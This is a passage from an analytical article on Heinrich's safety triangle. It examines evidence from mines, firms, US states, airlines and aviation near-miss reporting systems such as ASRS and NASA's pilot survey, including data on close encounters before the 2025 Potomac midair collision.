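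Gallivan and colleagues also say that much of the effort spent analysing near misses may be wasted unless someone shows that near misses share causes with severe incidents. Their evidence for this is much weaker than their case against proportionality, because reports of minor incidents can reveal causes whatever the ratio is.

### Why pooled ratios shift

A workplace's ratio of near misses to accidents can change a lot just because the mix of accident types changes, even if each type is as dangerous as before and staff report just as readily.

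Suppose that workers on a site trip over hoses and cables 1,000 times a year, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious injury each time. They also do 10 jobs a year at height without a harness, each with a 1-in-5 chance of serious injury. The expected number of serious injuries is 3 a year, 1 from the trips and 2 from the jobs at height. The site then tries one of two improvements.

| Case | Trips | Jobs at height | All events | Expected serious injuries | Other events per serious injury |
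|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 | 3 | about 336 |
| Half as many trips | 500 | 10 | 510 | 2.5 | 203 |
| Half as many jobs at height | 1,000 | 5 | 1,005 | 2 | about 502 |

Tidying away the hoses cuts hazardous events by about 50% but expected serious injuries by only 17%, an effect similar to eliminating the mix-ups of mild fluids on the hospital ward. A manager who relied on the original ratio would predict about 1.5 serious injuries, when the expected number is 2.5. Halving the jobs at height prevents twice as many serious injuries as tidying away the hoses, but it reduces the number of hazardous events by just 0.5%, too little to notice.

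The ratio starts out close to Heinrich's by coincidence. It combines two ratios, 999 to 1 for trips and 4 to 1 for jobs at height, so it changes with the proportion of trips to jobs at height.

The same arithmetic can explain part of the spread in the ratio studies. A creamery and an oil platform have different mixtures of hazards, so their ratios would differ even if their staff recorded everything. It could also explain some of the drift in national figures. If people move from mines and shipyards into shops and offices, the country's ratio will change even if no job becomes safer. Nobody has shown that such a shift changed the ratio between the two British surveys, but it probably played some part.

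Separating the hazards solves this problem. In all three rows, the ratio for trips is 999 to 1 and the ratio for jobs at height is 4 to 1. Separating them roughly follows Busch's reading of Heinrich, in which slips are compared only with other slips. But serious injuries are rare, and splitting them by hazard leaves even fewer in each group. To know its ratio for trips to within about 20%, the site would need to observe around 100 serious injuries from trips. At one a year, this would take a century, and the floors, boots and workers would change in that time.

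### The ratio run backwards

Near misses are hard to count, so researchers sometimes calculate them from the number of accidents. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* for explosions in Chinese foundries, where molten metal can explode on contact with water. They knew of only one such accident since 2001, a 2012 explosion at the Anshan Iron and Steel Group that killed 13 workers and injured 17. Because one event is very little to base a frequency on, they placed it at the top of Heinrich's triangle and inferred that 29 minor-injury accidents and 300 no-injury accidents had also occurred.

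They report a frequency of 1.25 in 1,000 per year. They don't show the calculation, but dividing their 330 accidents by their 24,000 foundries and 11 years gives exactly that figure. They had evidence of one of those 330 accidents.

The other 329 change the result a lot. Xu and colleagues multiply a frequency score by a severity score to get a risk level, and both scores go up to at least 5. Here is their calculation next to one that uses only the actual explosion.

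| | With the inferred accidents | With the one known explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 330 | 1 |
| Frequency per foundry per year | 1.25 in 1,000 | 3.8 in 1,000,000 |
| Frequency score | 5, "probable" | 2, "improbable" |
| Severity score | 5, "catastrophic" | 5, "catastrophic" |
| Risk level | 25 | 10 |
| Required response | Safety measures immediately | Safety measures as conditions allow |

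The first column also combines a frequency and a severity that don't belong together. The frequency comes from 330 accidents, 300 of which supposedly hurt nobody, but the severity comes from the one that killed 13 people. In effect, every harmless splash of metal is counted as a catastrophe. Xu and colleagues propose 21 safety measures, which they calculate would reduce the risk level to between 5 and 10. The known explosion alone gives a level of 10 without any of these measures.

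They introduce the ratio as if it rested on a large body of data, writing that the triangle "encompasses 550 000 mechanical accidents", made up of 1,666 fatal and major injuries, 48,334 minor injuries and a remainder without injury. But these figures are just 550,000 divided in the proportions 1 to 29 to 300. Heinrich himself never claimed more than "over 5,000 cases" for the ratio.

The 300 is an assumption rather than a finding, because the calculation would have produced it whether the foundries had had five harmless explosions or 5,000. In 2011, before the accident at Anshan, the same calculation would have produced zero hidden accidents, and a year later it would have produced 329. If Xu and colleagues had counted the 30 casualties as 30 major injuries, which is closer to how Heinrich's insurers would have filed them, they would have inferred 9,000 no-injury accidents from the same explosion.

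Thirteen deaths are reason enough to keep water away from molten metal. Foundries may well have many small explosions that are missing from the ministry's records, but someone would have to ask the foundries to find out how many.

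## Do more minor events go with more deaths?

Near misses and small injuries could be a useful warning even if their ratio to deaths varies a lot. If workplaces that have more of them also tend to have more deaths, a safety manager can learn something from a rising count without assuming a fixed ratio such as 300 to 1. Checking this requires records of both kinds of event from many workplaces, and a measure of how much work each workplace did.

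### American mines

US mines must report injuries and also certain dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as unplanned roof falls, failures of hoisting equipment, and fires that burn for more than half an hour after discovery. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, used these reports to follow 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a given year, which is roughly one such year for every 300 years of operation, judging by how long the mines stayed open.

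Yorio and Moore tested whether the events at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. They used logistic regression, which estimates an odds ratio, the factor by which each extra event multiplies the odds of a death. An odds ratio of 1 means the odds don't change. They first tested each type of event alone, then put all four types into one model with the hours worked.

| Event in the previous year | Number recorded | Odds ratio, alone | Odds ratio, allowing for hours and the other types |
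|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury needing only medical treatment | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the effect in the third column comes from mine size, since a mine with a thousand workers has more incidents of every kind than a gravel pit with five. After the adjustment, an extra near miss still goes with 2% higher odds of a death. For a typical mine, this would raise the yearly chance of a death from about 0.33% to 0.34%. That might help a regulator choose which of several thousand mines to inspect, but it would hardly help a manager predict a death.

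Even the 2% may not come from the near misses themselves. About three-quarters of them were falls of the roof or the working face, and almost half of the mines were sand and gravel operations, which have no roof. A near miss in these data therefore partly indicates that a mine is underground. Underground mines may be more dangerous for other reasons, and the adjusted model doesn't include the type of mine.

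The model also combines differences between mines with changes within each one, so it can't show that a mine that reduced its roof falls would later have fewer deaths. Yorio and Moore still conclude that after a reduction in minor events, "a decline of an unknown proportion should be expected" in serious ones. They could be right, but they didn't study any campaign to reduce minor events.

They also looked for the pyramid's shape, expecting more severe events to have larger effects. Injuries needing only medical treatment did not fit this pattern, because they predicted deaths better than injuries with lost days did. When they regrouped the mines by total days lost, the odds of a death rose in clear steps. Mines with more than 100 lost days had 17 times the odds of a death the following year compared with mines that had none, or 2.7 times after allowing for hours worked. However, the researchers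 chose the boundaries (16 and 100 days) after trying various groupings and looking for noticeable differences, which partly explains why the steps are so clear.

Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 near misses have the same effect on the chance of a death as one disabling injury. This appears to come from dividing 6.63 by 0.08, which is a mistake because odds ratios multiply. Raising 1.08 to the 25th power gives slightly more than 6.63, so the answer should be about 25. With the adjusted odds ratios, it is about 16. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) repeats the figure of 83 for an audience of mining engineers, but it presents the same data, so it isn't a second test.

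*Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to one, although its period of 2006 to 2017 overlaps with the earlier study's. It covers 24,910 mines and 413 fatal events. After adjustment for hours worked, each near miss was associated with 3% higher odds of a death the next year, each injury with lost days with 2% higher odds, and each injury needing only treatment with 4% higher odds. Disabling injuries, the strongest predictor in the earlier study, no longer predicted deaths significantly. This may be partly because the later study modelled each type of injury separately. Near misses are the only type of event that predicted deaths in both studies after adjustment.

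Yorio and colleagues then tested whether deaths predicted later near misses and injuries. After a year with a death, a mine was 67% more likely to report near misses, but its injuries did not rise significantly. They interpret this as a change in reporting, with the death making workers more willing to speak up. If so, some near-miss reports that seem to predict deaths are responses to earlier deaths. A dangerous mine might have a death, report more near misses the next year, and then have another death for the same reasons as the first. This can't fully explain the link between near misses and later deaths, because in the 2018 study only 69 of the 574 mines with any deaths had them in more than one year.

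Managers' reactions can also hide a real link. Yorio and colleagues describe a five-year study of one infrastructure project, where injury rates predicted later changes in safety talks and audits, which in turn predicted later injury rates. If a rise in small injuries prompts managers to fix something that would have killed somebody, the data will show many minor events followed by no deaths. The result may then depend on how long researchers wait before counting the deaths. Yorio and Moore waited a year, partly because their monthly models had so many zeros that no type of event predicted anything.

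### Chilean firms

Marshall, Hirmas and Singer (2018), in *Heinrich's pyramid and occupational safety*, used 28 months of data from more than 50,000 Chilean firms to test the stronger claim that deaths fall in proportion to accidents. They concluded that the pyramid is statistically invalid, but that the discrepancy is small enough for the pyramid to be valid in practice.

*Evaluación de la Incidencia de accidentes e incidentes en accidentes graves* (Marshall, 2015), the project report behind the article, first estimates each firm's accident rate and the shares of its accidents that were minor, serious and fatal. It then examines how the fatal share changes with the accident rate, on logarithmic scales. A slope of 0 would mean that a firm with half the accident rate of another also has half the death rate, as the pyramid predicts. A slope of about −1 would mean that the two firms have the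 same death rate, because the first has fewer non-fatal accidents but not fewer fatal ones.

The slopes for deaths ranged from −0.012 in electricity, gas and water to −0.100 in mining. Even at −0.100, halving the accident rate would go with a 46% fall in deaths. Taken at face value, this is the best evidence for proportionality so far.

But hardly any of the firms had a death. Firms with any accidents averaged about eight, and only about one accident in 1,700 was fatal. To estimate the share of accidents that are fatal at a firm with no deaths, the model starts from the average for all firms and adjusts it slightly. Suppose that two firms of the same size had no deaths, but one had four accidents and the other eight. With Marshall's parameters for all firms together, their estimated fatal shares are about 0.056% and 0.052%. These two estimates give a slope of roughly −0.09, within the range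 that Marshall reports, and they would be the same whether or not minor accidents and deaths are linked. So the nearly flat slopes may reflect the model more than the Chilean firms. A more direct test would have been to compare total deaths at firms with low accident rates with total deaths at firms with high ones.

### States with few injuries and many deaths

Some comparisons give the opposite result. John Mendeloff and Rachel Burns compared construction injuries across American states for 2003–2005 and 2006–2008 (RAND, *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates*, 2012). Alabama, Arkansas, Georgia, Kentucky, Louisiana and Tennessee had few reported injuries but many deaths. The pattern was reversed in Arizona, California, Maine, Oregon, Washington and Wisconsin.

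Mendeloff and Gray (2020), in *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*, extended the comparison to 24 states from 1996 to 2014. The correlation between injury and death rates was −0.37. Employers in Georgia reported injuries at half the rate of those in Wisconsin, but construction workers there died at 2.5 times the rate. Mendeloff and Gray call the correlation significantly negative, which is slightly too strong because, with only 24 states, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.67 to just above zero. The interval still rules out the strong positive correlation we would expect if the pyramid were right.

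They think the explanation is that some employers discourage workers from reporting injuries, and that those employers also tend to care less about safety. Injury counts are therefore unreliable, but death counts are good because deaths are hard to hide. Workers' compensation rules probably contribute. In states where an injured worker waits seven days for benefits, the reported injury rate is 30% to 40% lower than where the wait is three days. In *Explaining State-Level Variations in Construction Fatality Rates*, Mendeloff and Gray report that states with the longer wait also had substantially higher death rates in construction, but they warn that the waiting period is evidently a proxy for other features of those states.

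Mendeloff and Gray argue that if deaths and small injuries simply had different causes, the correlation would be near zero rather than negative. They had also left out deaths from road accidents and violence, which account for few non-fatal injuries. The negative correlation doesn't seem to come from some states doing more heavy construction, which is more deadly, because it was even stronger among specialty trades contractors alone.

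If they are right about reporting, the state figures don't refute the pyramid. Two states of the same size could both have 100 minor injuries for every death. Say the safer one has 10 deaths and 1,000 minor injuries, and its employers record 80% of the injuries, or 800. The more dangerous one has 15 deaths and 1,500 minor injuries, but its employers record only 40%, or 600. The state with fewer recorded injuries then has more deaths, even though the true ratio is the same in both.

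This also helps explain why the mines gave a positive result. They all report to one federal agency under one set of rules, and a roof fall is harder to overlook than a sprained wrist. When sites are fairly similar in how likely they are to report an event, differences in their recorded counts mostly reflect differences in how many events occurred.

In 1999, opponents of a proposal to make firms set up safety programmes pointed out that California, Washington and Oregon already had such rules and had above-average rates of lost-workday injuries. They overlooked that all three states had death rates well below average.

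Reporting can also vary within an industry. Yorio and colleagues cite studies of construction in which pushing an already low number of injuries towards zero was associated with a greater likelihood of deaths. One explanation they mention is that pressure to show good numbers encourages people to keep quiet about risks, which then build up unseen.

Trends over time also count against strict proportionality. Marshall notes that non-fatal accidents in the United States fell by 51% over 15 years, while fatal ones fell by only 25.5%. Manuele makes a similar argument from insurance claims, which fell fastest for the least serious injuries. Employers may have become better at preventing small accidents than deadly ones, or less inclined to record the small ones.

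### Airlines and the shortage of crashes

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Alexander Wang looked for a link between non-fatal events and deaths at major US airlines in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000). For January 1990 to March 1996, they compared each airline's rate of non-fatal events per 100,000 departures with a passenger's risk of dying on a randomly chosen flight.

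| Type of non-fatal event | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

All four are negative, so the airlines with more non-fatal events had, if anything, less deadly records. Barnett and Wang concluded that such events are important for learning how to prevent accidents but don't help measure an airline's current safety.

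We can't infer from this that incidents make an airline safer. Few airlines qualified as major, and even with ten, a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. The death risks are also very noisy. From 1987 to 1996, the big national airlines made 44.7 million flights, and passengers died in 15 accidents. USAir had by far the worst record, but Barnett and Wang calculate an 11% chance that some airline would have done as badly if all were equally safe. In the previous decade, USAir's death risk had been about one-fifth that of the others. If the airlines' death risks differed mainly because of luck, incident rates could not have predicted them well.

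The comparison also has a small built-in bias. If a serious accident kills a passenger, the airline's death risk rises and the accident is left out of its non-fatal count. This lowers the correlation, and would matter most for serious accidents because they are the rarest, which may partly explain why their correlation is the lowest.

Barnett (2007), in *Measure for measure*, compared years instead of airlines and found a correlation of −0.18 between accidents per million departures and death risk for 1987 to 2006. But even the rate of fatal accidents, which counts the crashes in which passengers died, had a correlation of only 0.41 with death risk. The two differ because death risk weights each crash by the share of passengers killed, so one bad crash can account for most of a year's death risk. Death risk therefore varies so much from year to year that almost any measure would correlate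 weakly with it.

The longer trend is harder to attribute to chance. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents at the major US airlines doubled, while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds. More complete reporting could explain some of this. Barnett suggests another reason, using the example of an Air Canada Boeing 767 that ran out of fuel at cruising altitude in 1983. The pilots landed it on an abandoned airstrip in Manitoba and nobody died. It was officially an accident, but many people found it more reassuring than horrifying. Good pilots and fireproof cabins lower the probability of harm when something goes wrong, so some accidents that would have been fatal can become non-fatal.

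### Do they have the same causes?

Moore and colleagues add to the mining evidence mainly by breaking down each kind of event by cause. They list only the ten most common causes for each kind, so a dash in the table means the cause was not in the top ten.

| Cause | Deaths | Permanently disabling injuries | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 28.9% | 14.9% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
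| Machinery | 18.8% | 23.9% | 11.3% | – |
| Slip or fall | 9.8% | 3.0% | 24.7% | – |
| Roof fall | 8.8% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 73.2% |
| Handling material | – | 46.3% | 33.7% | – |

Handling material caused almost half of the disabling injuries but is not on the list for deaths. Powered haulage caused about 220 deaths and only about 95 recorded near misses, while roof falls caused about 240 near misses for every death. Mine trucks surely narrowly miss people more often than they kill them, but the reporting rules don't mention a truck that almost runs someone over, although they do cover a roof that falls on nobody. A mine operator would therefore learn almost nothing from the official near-miss count about the danger of powered haulage, the biggest cause of death in the industry.

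This makes it more puzzling that near misses predicted deaths at all. Marshall suggests they may have done so because minor and fatal accidents can have different causes that tend to occur together. A building firm that never trains its people to work at height will probably neglect other things too. Similarly, a badly run mine may have both more roof falls and more deaths under trucks. The roof falls would then be a sign that the mine is dangerous, but propping up the roof would not prevent the deaths under trucks.

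Marshall cites a study of falls in construction to show that causes can differ with severity even within one hazard. The fatal falls happened mostly in the afternoon, to workers without protective equipment. Serious but survivable falls happened in the morning and were attributed to poor awareness of the risk. He also cites contrary evidence from a study of 7,131 minor and serious accidents at one manufacturing company over five years, in which most individual accidents had the same causes whatever their severity.

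Linda Bellamy's 2015 study of Dutch accidents is the largest test. According to Yorio and colleagues, she concluded from 23,000 serious reportable incidents that frequent, milder incidents help explain the causes of severe ones, but only within the same hazard category. So a firm may learn something about falls from roofs by studying a fall from a low ladder, but nothing about explosions. This agrees with Busch's reading of Heinrich.

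The railway tests fit this too. Wright's comparison of British railway incidents, published as a journal article with Tjerk van der Schaaf in 2004, gave the common-cause hypothesis qualified support. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) repeated the test on Dutch trains that had passed a red signal, and found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses. Whether a train that passes a red signal hits another train can depend on little more than where the other train is, so it would be surprising if the causes differed much. The finding is useful to people who study red signals, but it can't be assumed to hold for a factory's whole list of mishaps.

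Results from air traffic control were more mixed. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* (Liang Cheng, Arnaldo Valdés and colleagues, 2019) analysed 87 cases in which commercial aircraft over Spain came too close together, 14 of them "serious" and 73 "major", the less severe grade. Some causes contributed to both grades through the same failures, and some appeared in only one grade. Others contributed to both grades but through different failures. Blocked radio communication, for example, could lead to a breakdown between pilot and controller in a serious incident, or to a fault in the communication system in a major one.

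Liang Cheng and colleagues took Heinrich's theory to imply that any cause of a serious incident should also appear among the less serious ones. Some causes did not, which they attributed to the limits of their sample. They suggested that the missing causes would turn up if they included other flights, such as encounters between military and civil aircraft. Perhaps they would, but explaining the missing causes this way makes the study a weak test of the theory. The sample also includes only 14 serious incidents, so a cause present in 5% of such incidents has about an even chance of not appearing in it. Since none of the 87 cases was a collision, the study compares only near misses of different severity, and leaves open whether collisions have the same causes.

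### Texas City and the serious-injury programmes

On March 23, 2005, an explosion and fire killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery, where injury figures had been good. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and concluded that the standard injury rates "do not effectively predict a facility's risk for a catastrophic event". Yorio and colleagues report that the board advised regulators not to rely on traditional injury data when choosing which plants to inspect.

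One disaster at a site with good injury figures can't show that such figures are useless. We would also need to know how many refineries with equally good figures had no disaster, and how those with bad figures fared. But there is reason to believe the Board, because injury rates at a refinery mostly count slips, cuts and strains, which a plant can reduce with better gloves and floors without making an explosion any less likely. The relevant near misses would have been earlier occasions when flammable liquid or vapour went where it shouldn't, and an injury rate leaves those out if nobody got hurt.

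The mining studies don't contradict this, because they provide very little evidence about disasters. Yorio and colleagues counted the 2010 Upper Big Branch explosion, which killed 29 miners, as one fatal event, the same as a truck accident that kills one miner. This was sensible, since one explosion could otherwise have dominated the results, but it means that their odds ratios are almost entirely about accidents that kill one person.

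Some companies have responded by shifting their attention from injuries in general to those that kill or permanently disable. Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention*, argues for this shift with a scenario in which a site that has beaten its injury target is preparing to celebrate. Within two months it has one death and two life-altering injuries, and its safety leaders can't understand how. But deaths are so rare at any one site that one will sometimes follow a good year by chance, even if injury rates are a fairly good guide to the risk of death.

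ORC, an American consultancy, set up a task force on deaths and serious injuries. The trade magazine article *Preventing death on the job* (ISHN) reports that task force members had contributed more than 70 cases of deaths and near-deaths for root-cause analysis. These cases are worth collecting because they involve the harm the companies most want to prevent. But to find out whether serious accidents have different causes from minor ones, the task force would have to investigate a sample of cuts and sprains just as thoroughly.

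## What do aviation's near-miss reports measure?

The comparisons of mines, states and airlines all depended on how completely people had recorded minor events. Aviation offers an unusual chance to check how complete the reports are, because radar and cockpit equipment record where aircraft were even if no pilot writes anything down. The United States also has a long-running national system for collecting near-miss reports, and once paid for a large survey of pilots to find out how often near misses really happen.

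### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their clearance to approach Dulles Airport near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for sending such a warning to pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's safety newsletter *CALLBACK*.

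The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, decided to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and asked NASA to design and run it. Pilots who report their own mistakes to the FAA are telling the agency that can suspend their licences. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from an association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. NASA has no enforcement role over pilots. The FAA funds the system, which NASA began operating on April 15, 1976.

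Suppose a first officer climbs 400 feet above the altitude a controller assigned. She can report this to NASA on a form, either directly or through her airline's reporting programme. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can file reports too. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happens next. Specialists screen the report for hazards and alert the people who could deal with any critical ones. Analysts then combine the report with any others about the same event, remove identifying details, and code it so that people can find it in a public database that goes back to 1988. NASA also issues safety bulletins and holds monthly calls with the industry, but it can't order anyone to fix a hazard.

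In return for reporting, the first officer gets some protection. A federal regulation prohibits the FAA from using ASRS reports to punish people. The FAA may still learn of her mistake another way, such as from radar, and find that she broke a rule. But its policy is to waive the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, she sent her report within ten days, and the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

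### Why the number of reports is not a rate

ASRS received an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025, according to the *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for charter operators. That would be more than 130,000 a year, but the total doesn't measure how often things go wrong. NASA warns in the collections of reports it publishes that people submit them voluntarily and that they are not a random sample of events.

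*Aviation Safety* (2009), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, cites an example from the ASRS director. In 2006, a regional jet in Kentucky tried to take off from a runway that was too short, and 49 people died. Reports of pilots using the wrong runway then spiked. Pilots are unlikely to have started confusing runways more often after the crash. If anything, they were probably more careful, but they had just learned that this mistake could kill people and was worth reporting.

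Protection from penalties raises the count in a similar way. If the FAA offers more generous protection, or NASA replaces a paper form with a quick online one, pilots will probably report a larger share of their mistakes. The count then rises although the risk is the same, as on the hospital ward where staff reported twice as readily.

The protection also affects which events people report. A pilot who has broken a rule and suspects that a controller noticed has a strong incentive to file within ten days. If two aircraft pass alarmingly close while everyone follows the rules, nobody needs the protection. An analyst who compared the two kinds of report could easily conclude that broken rules were the bigger problem, even if the legal encounters were more dangerous.

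Several people may also report the same event. ACSF's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* lists 2,079 reports of 1,458 events in the foundation's own programme, or about 1.4 reports per event. If captains and first officers had always each filed separately, there would have been more reports of the same number of events.

A falling count is just as hard to interpret. Reports to the foundation's programme fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and regulatory violations fell from six to none. The foundation suggested that winter weather and holiday traffic might have raised the January figure, that operators might have become safer, or that fewer people were taking part. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, thought lower participation might be the more likely explanation because reporting elsewhere remained high. But most ASRS reports don't come from charter operators, so charter flights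 could have become safer even though reporting to ASRS held steady. The drop in violations could support that, although six is a small number.

In its annual overview, the foundation called the year's lower volume of reports an encouraging sign that its members' safety measures were working. It also planned to make sure that "Reporting Fatigue" was not a factor. It needed to rule out fatigue before drawing that conclusion, because members who were tired of filling in forms would file fewer reports even if safety had not improved.

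### NASA's survey of pilots

NASA tried to solve these problems by choosing which pilots to ask. It started the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS) in 1997, after a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. NASA planned to interview random samples of pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants for years so that the industry could see whether hazardous events were becoming more or less common, but it ended up surveying only pilots.

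Interviewers telephoned airline pilots and asked how many hours and flights they had flown in a recent period, usually the last 60 days. They then asked how many times certain events had happened in that period, such as a bird strike, an engine failure or severe turbulence. Dividing the number of events by the number of flights gives a rate. ASRS can't provide this rate, because its reports don't show how many flights its potential reporters made or what share of their mishaps they reported.

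NASA's researchers ran experiments on how pilots remember events and grouped the survey questions to match, by cause and by phase of flight. In a trial with 600 pilots, they compared three ways of interviewing and six recall periods. Longer periods yielded more events, which matters when an event is rare, but required pilots to remember further back. The full survey began in 2001, and interviewers had completed more than 25,000 interviews with airline pilots by the end of 2004.

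NASA then had trouble deciding what to do with the answers. It set up working groups of people from the industry to check the data, but never gave them the raw figures and disbanded them before they reached agreement. The FAA thought some questions were too broad or subjective, and wanted others to cover causes. NASA's researchers rejected most of these changes because they would have made it harder to compare one year with the next.

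An Associated Press reporter requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act, and NASA refused, partly because it said releasing them could harm airlines' business and public confidence in them. In October 2007, the AP quoted an unnamed person familiar with the results as saying that pilots had described at least twice as many bird strikes, near midair collisions and runway incursions as other government systems showed. The House Committee on Science and Technology held a hearing that month, and NASA later released a redacted version of the data.

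If the claim was right, the official systems missed at least half of these events. But a survey of pilots can count one event several times. If two-pilot airliners made 1,000 flights and hit birds on ten of them, a survey of every pilot would record 20 bird strikes, twice the true number. Dividing by the 2,000 flights that the same pilots would report gives the right rate of 1%. But a near collision between two airliners could be reported by four pilots, so even the rate per flight would count it twice, once for each aircraft. Some of the reported gap may therefore be double counting. GAO found that nobody had fully analysed the data or compared them with other sources, so the gap remains unverified.

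Later reviews reached different conclusions. NASA OIG's *Final Memorandum on the Review of the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2008) traced the project to the White House commission. According to GAO, NASA's inspector general found that the survey had met many of its objectives, but that NASA had neither validated the data nor published an analysis. GAO itself called the project a successful proof of concept whose limitations a new survey could overcome.

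The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) was harsher. It approved of the random sampling and trained interviewers, but found that NASA's list of pilots over-represented crews of wide-body aircraft and under-represented crews of small ones. The contractor also couldn't find good telephone numbers for 9,480 of the 52,570 airline pilots it had selected. Some questions asked for information that a pilot could have learned only from a post-flight analysis.

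The biggest problem was that many of the reported counts were implausibly large and pilots often rounded their figures. Such errors are especially damaging for rare events. If ten pilots in a sample of 1,000 each had one engine failure, and an interviewer entered one of these as 100, the estimated rate would be about 11 times too high. The council thought that asking pilots to check their logbooks would have helped, as would questioning implausible answers during the interview.

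Some of these errors would matter less for trends. If pilots consistently reported twice as many bird strikes as occurred, a 10% rise would still appear as a 10% rise. But the council could not assume that the errors stayed constant for every type of event, and advised against using the public data to estimate rates or trends. It had seen only the redacted version, which grouped interviews by year and sorted flying hours into broad categories, so a better analysis of the original answers may still be possible.

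The council mostly criticizes how NASA carried out this survey, and a better survey could avoid many of the problems it describes. Random sampling removes the problem of pilots choosing whether to report, but the estimate still depends on what pilots remember and whether they understand the question. NASA handed an online version to the main pilots' union in 2007, but the union never fully put it into use.

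### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter. Six weeks later, investigators disclosed that airliners and helicopters had come close to one another near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. "There clearly were indicators, where safety trending could occur," NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told FlightGlobal.

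In this count, a close encounter means that two aircraft were less than one nautical mile (about 6,000 feet) apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. Many of these encounters were ordinary traffic. Controllers at the airport routinely let helicopter pilots keep their own distance from an airliner once they could see it, and the radar data don't show when they did this. NTSB investigators also collected other records of close encounters, which gave very different results.

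| Record | Period | Number | Average per year | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS reports | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 | The public |
| FAA near-midair-collision database, all aircraft | 1987–March 2021 | 30 | 0.9 | The public |
| Voluntary reports by airline pilots | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 | 17.9 | Airlines and the FAA's data-sharing programme |
| Voluntary reports by controllers | January 2011–August 2023 | 26 | 2.1 | The FAA and its data-sharing programme |
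| Mandatory reports by controllers | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 | 8.2 | The FAA and its data-sharing programme |
| Cockpit instructions to climb or descend because of a helicopter | 2021–2024 | 78 | about 20 | Airlines and the FAA's data-sharing programme |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 85 | about 26 | The FAA and its data-sharing programme |
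| Radar: within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes | January 2018–February 2025 | 348 | about 67 | The FAA |
| Radar: within one nautical mile and 400 feet | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 | about 4,700 | The FAA and its data-sharing programme |

The yearly figure for encounters within 500 feet comes from the NTSB's monthly average of 5.6, which implies that the data cover only 62 of the 86 months. The 85 pilot reports and the 85 closest radar encounters are unrelated, and the numbers match only by coincidence.

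The radar totals depend heavily on how close two aircraft must be to count. Reducing the horizontal limit from a nautical mile to 1,500 feet and the vertical limit from 400 feet to 200 cuts the count from 15,214 to 85. Gallivan and colleagues illustrated the same problem with birth weights. In a presentation to the NTSB's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), the head of the team that examined the data says that early and later estimates of close encounters conflicted and that no standard definition existed.

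The 17.9 pilot reports a year equal 68% of the number of closest radar encounters, 27% of the number within 500 feet and 0.4% of the number within a nautical mile. These percentages are not reporting probabilities, because pilots may have reported different encounters from the ones the radar analysis counted. The FAA's definition of a near midair collision also includes any encounter in which a pilot thinks there was a collision hazard, whatever the distance. Some pilots will not have noticed a helicopter passing close below them, or will have seen it and not considered it a hazard.

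### When automatic counts miss the danger

Radar and cockpit alarms can detect events without anyone filing a report, but they can still miss some. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that warns pilots about nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, instructs them to climb or descend. Between February 2020 and February 2025, crews near Reagan National received 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th among 257, so a regulator using this rate to look for dangerous airports would have had little reason to pick it.

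The rate was misleading because the system doesn't issue these instructions when an airliner is descending below 900 feet, where they would often be false alarms. The helicopter route beside the airport had a maximum altitude of 200 feet, so the system could not issue instructions to evade a helicopter where the collision happened, about 2,500 feet from the runway at an altitude of 278 feet. The jet's crew did get a traffic warning about 20 seconds before the collision. The system still issues these warnings at lower altitudes, but about half of the airliners using the airport were not set up to record them for safety analysis.

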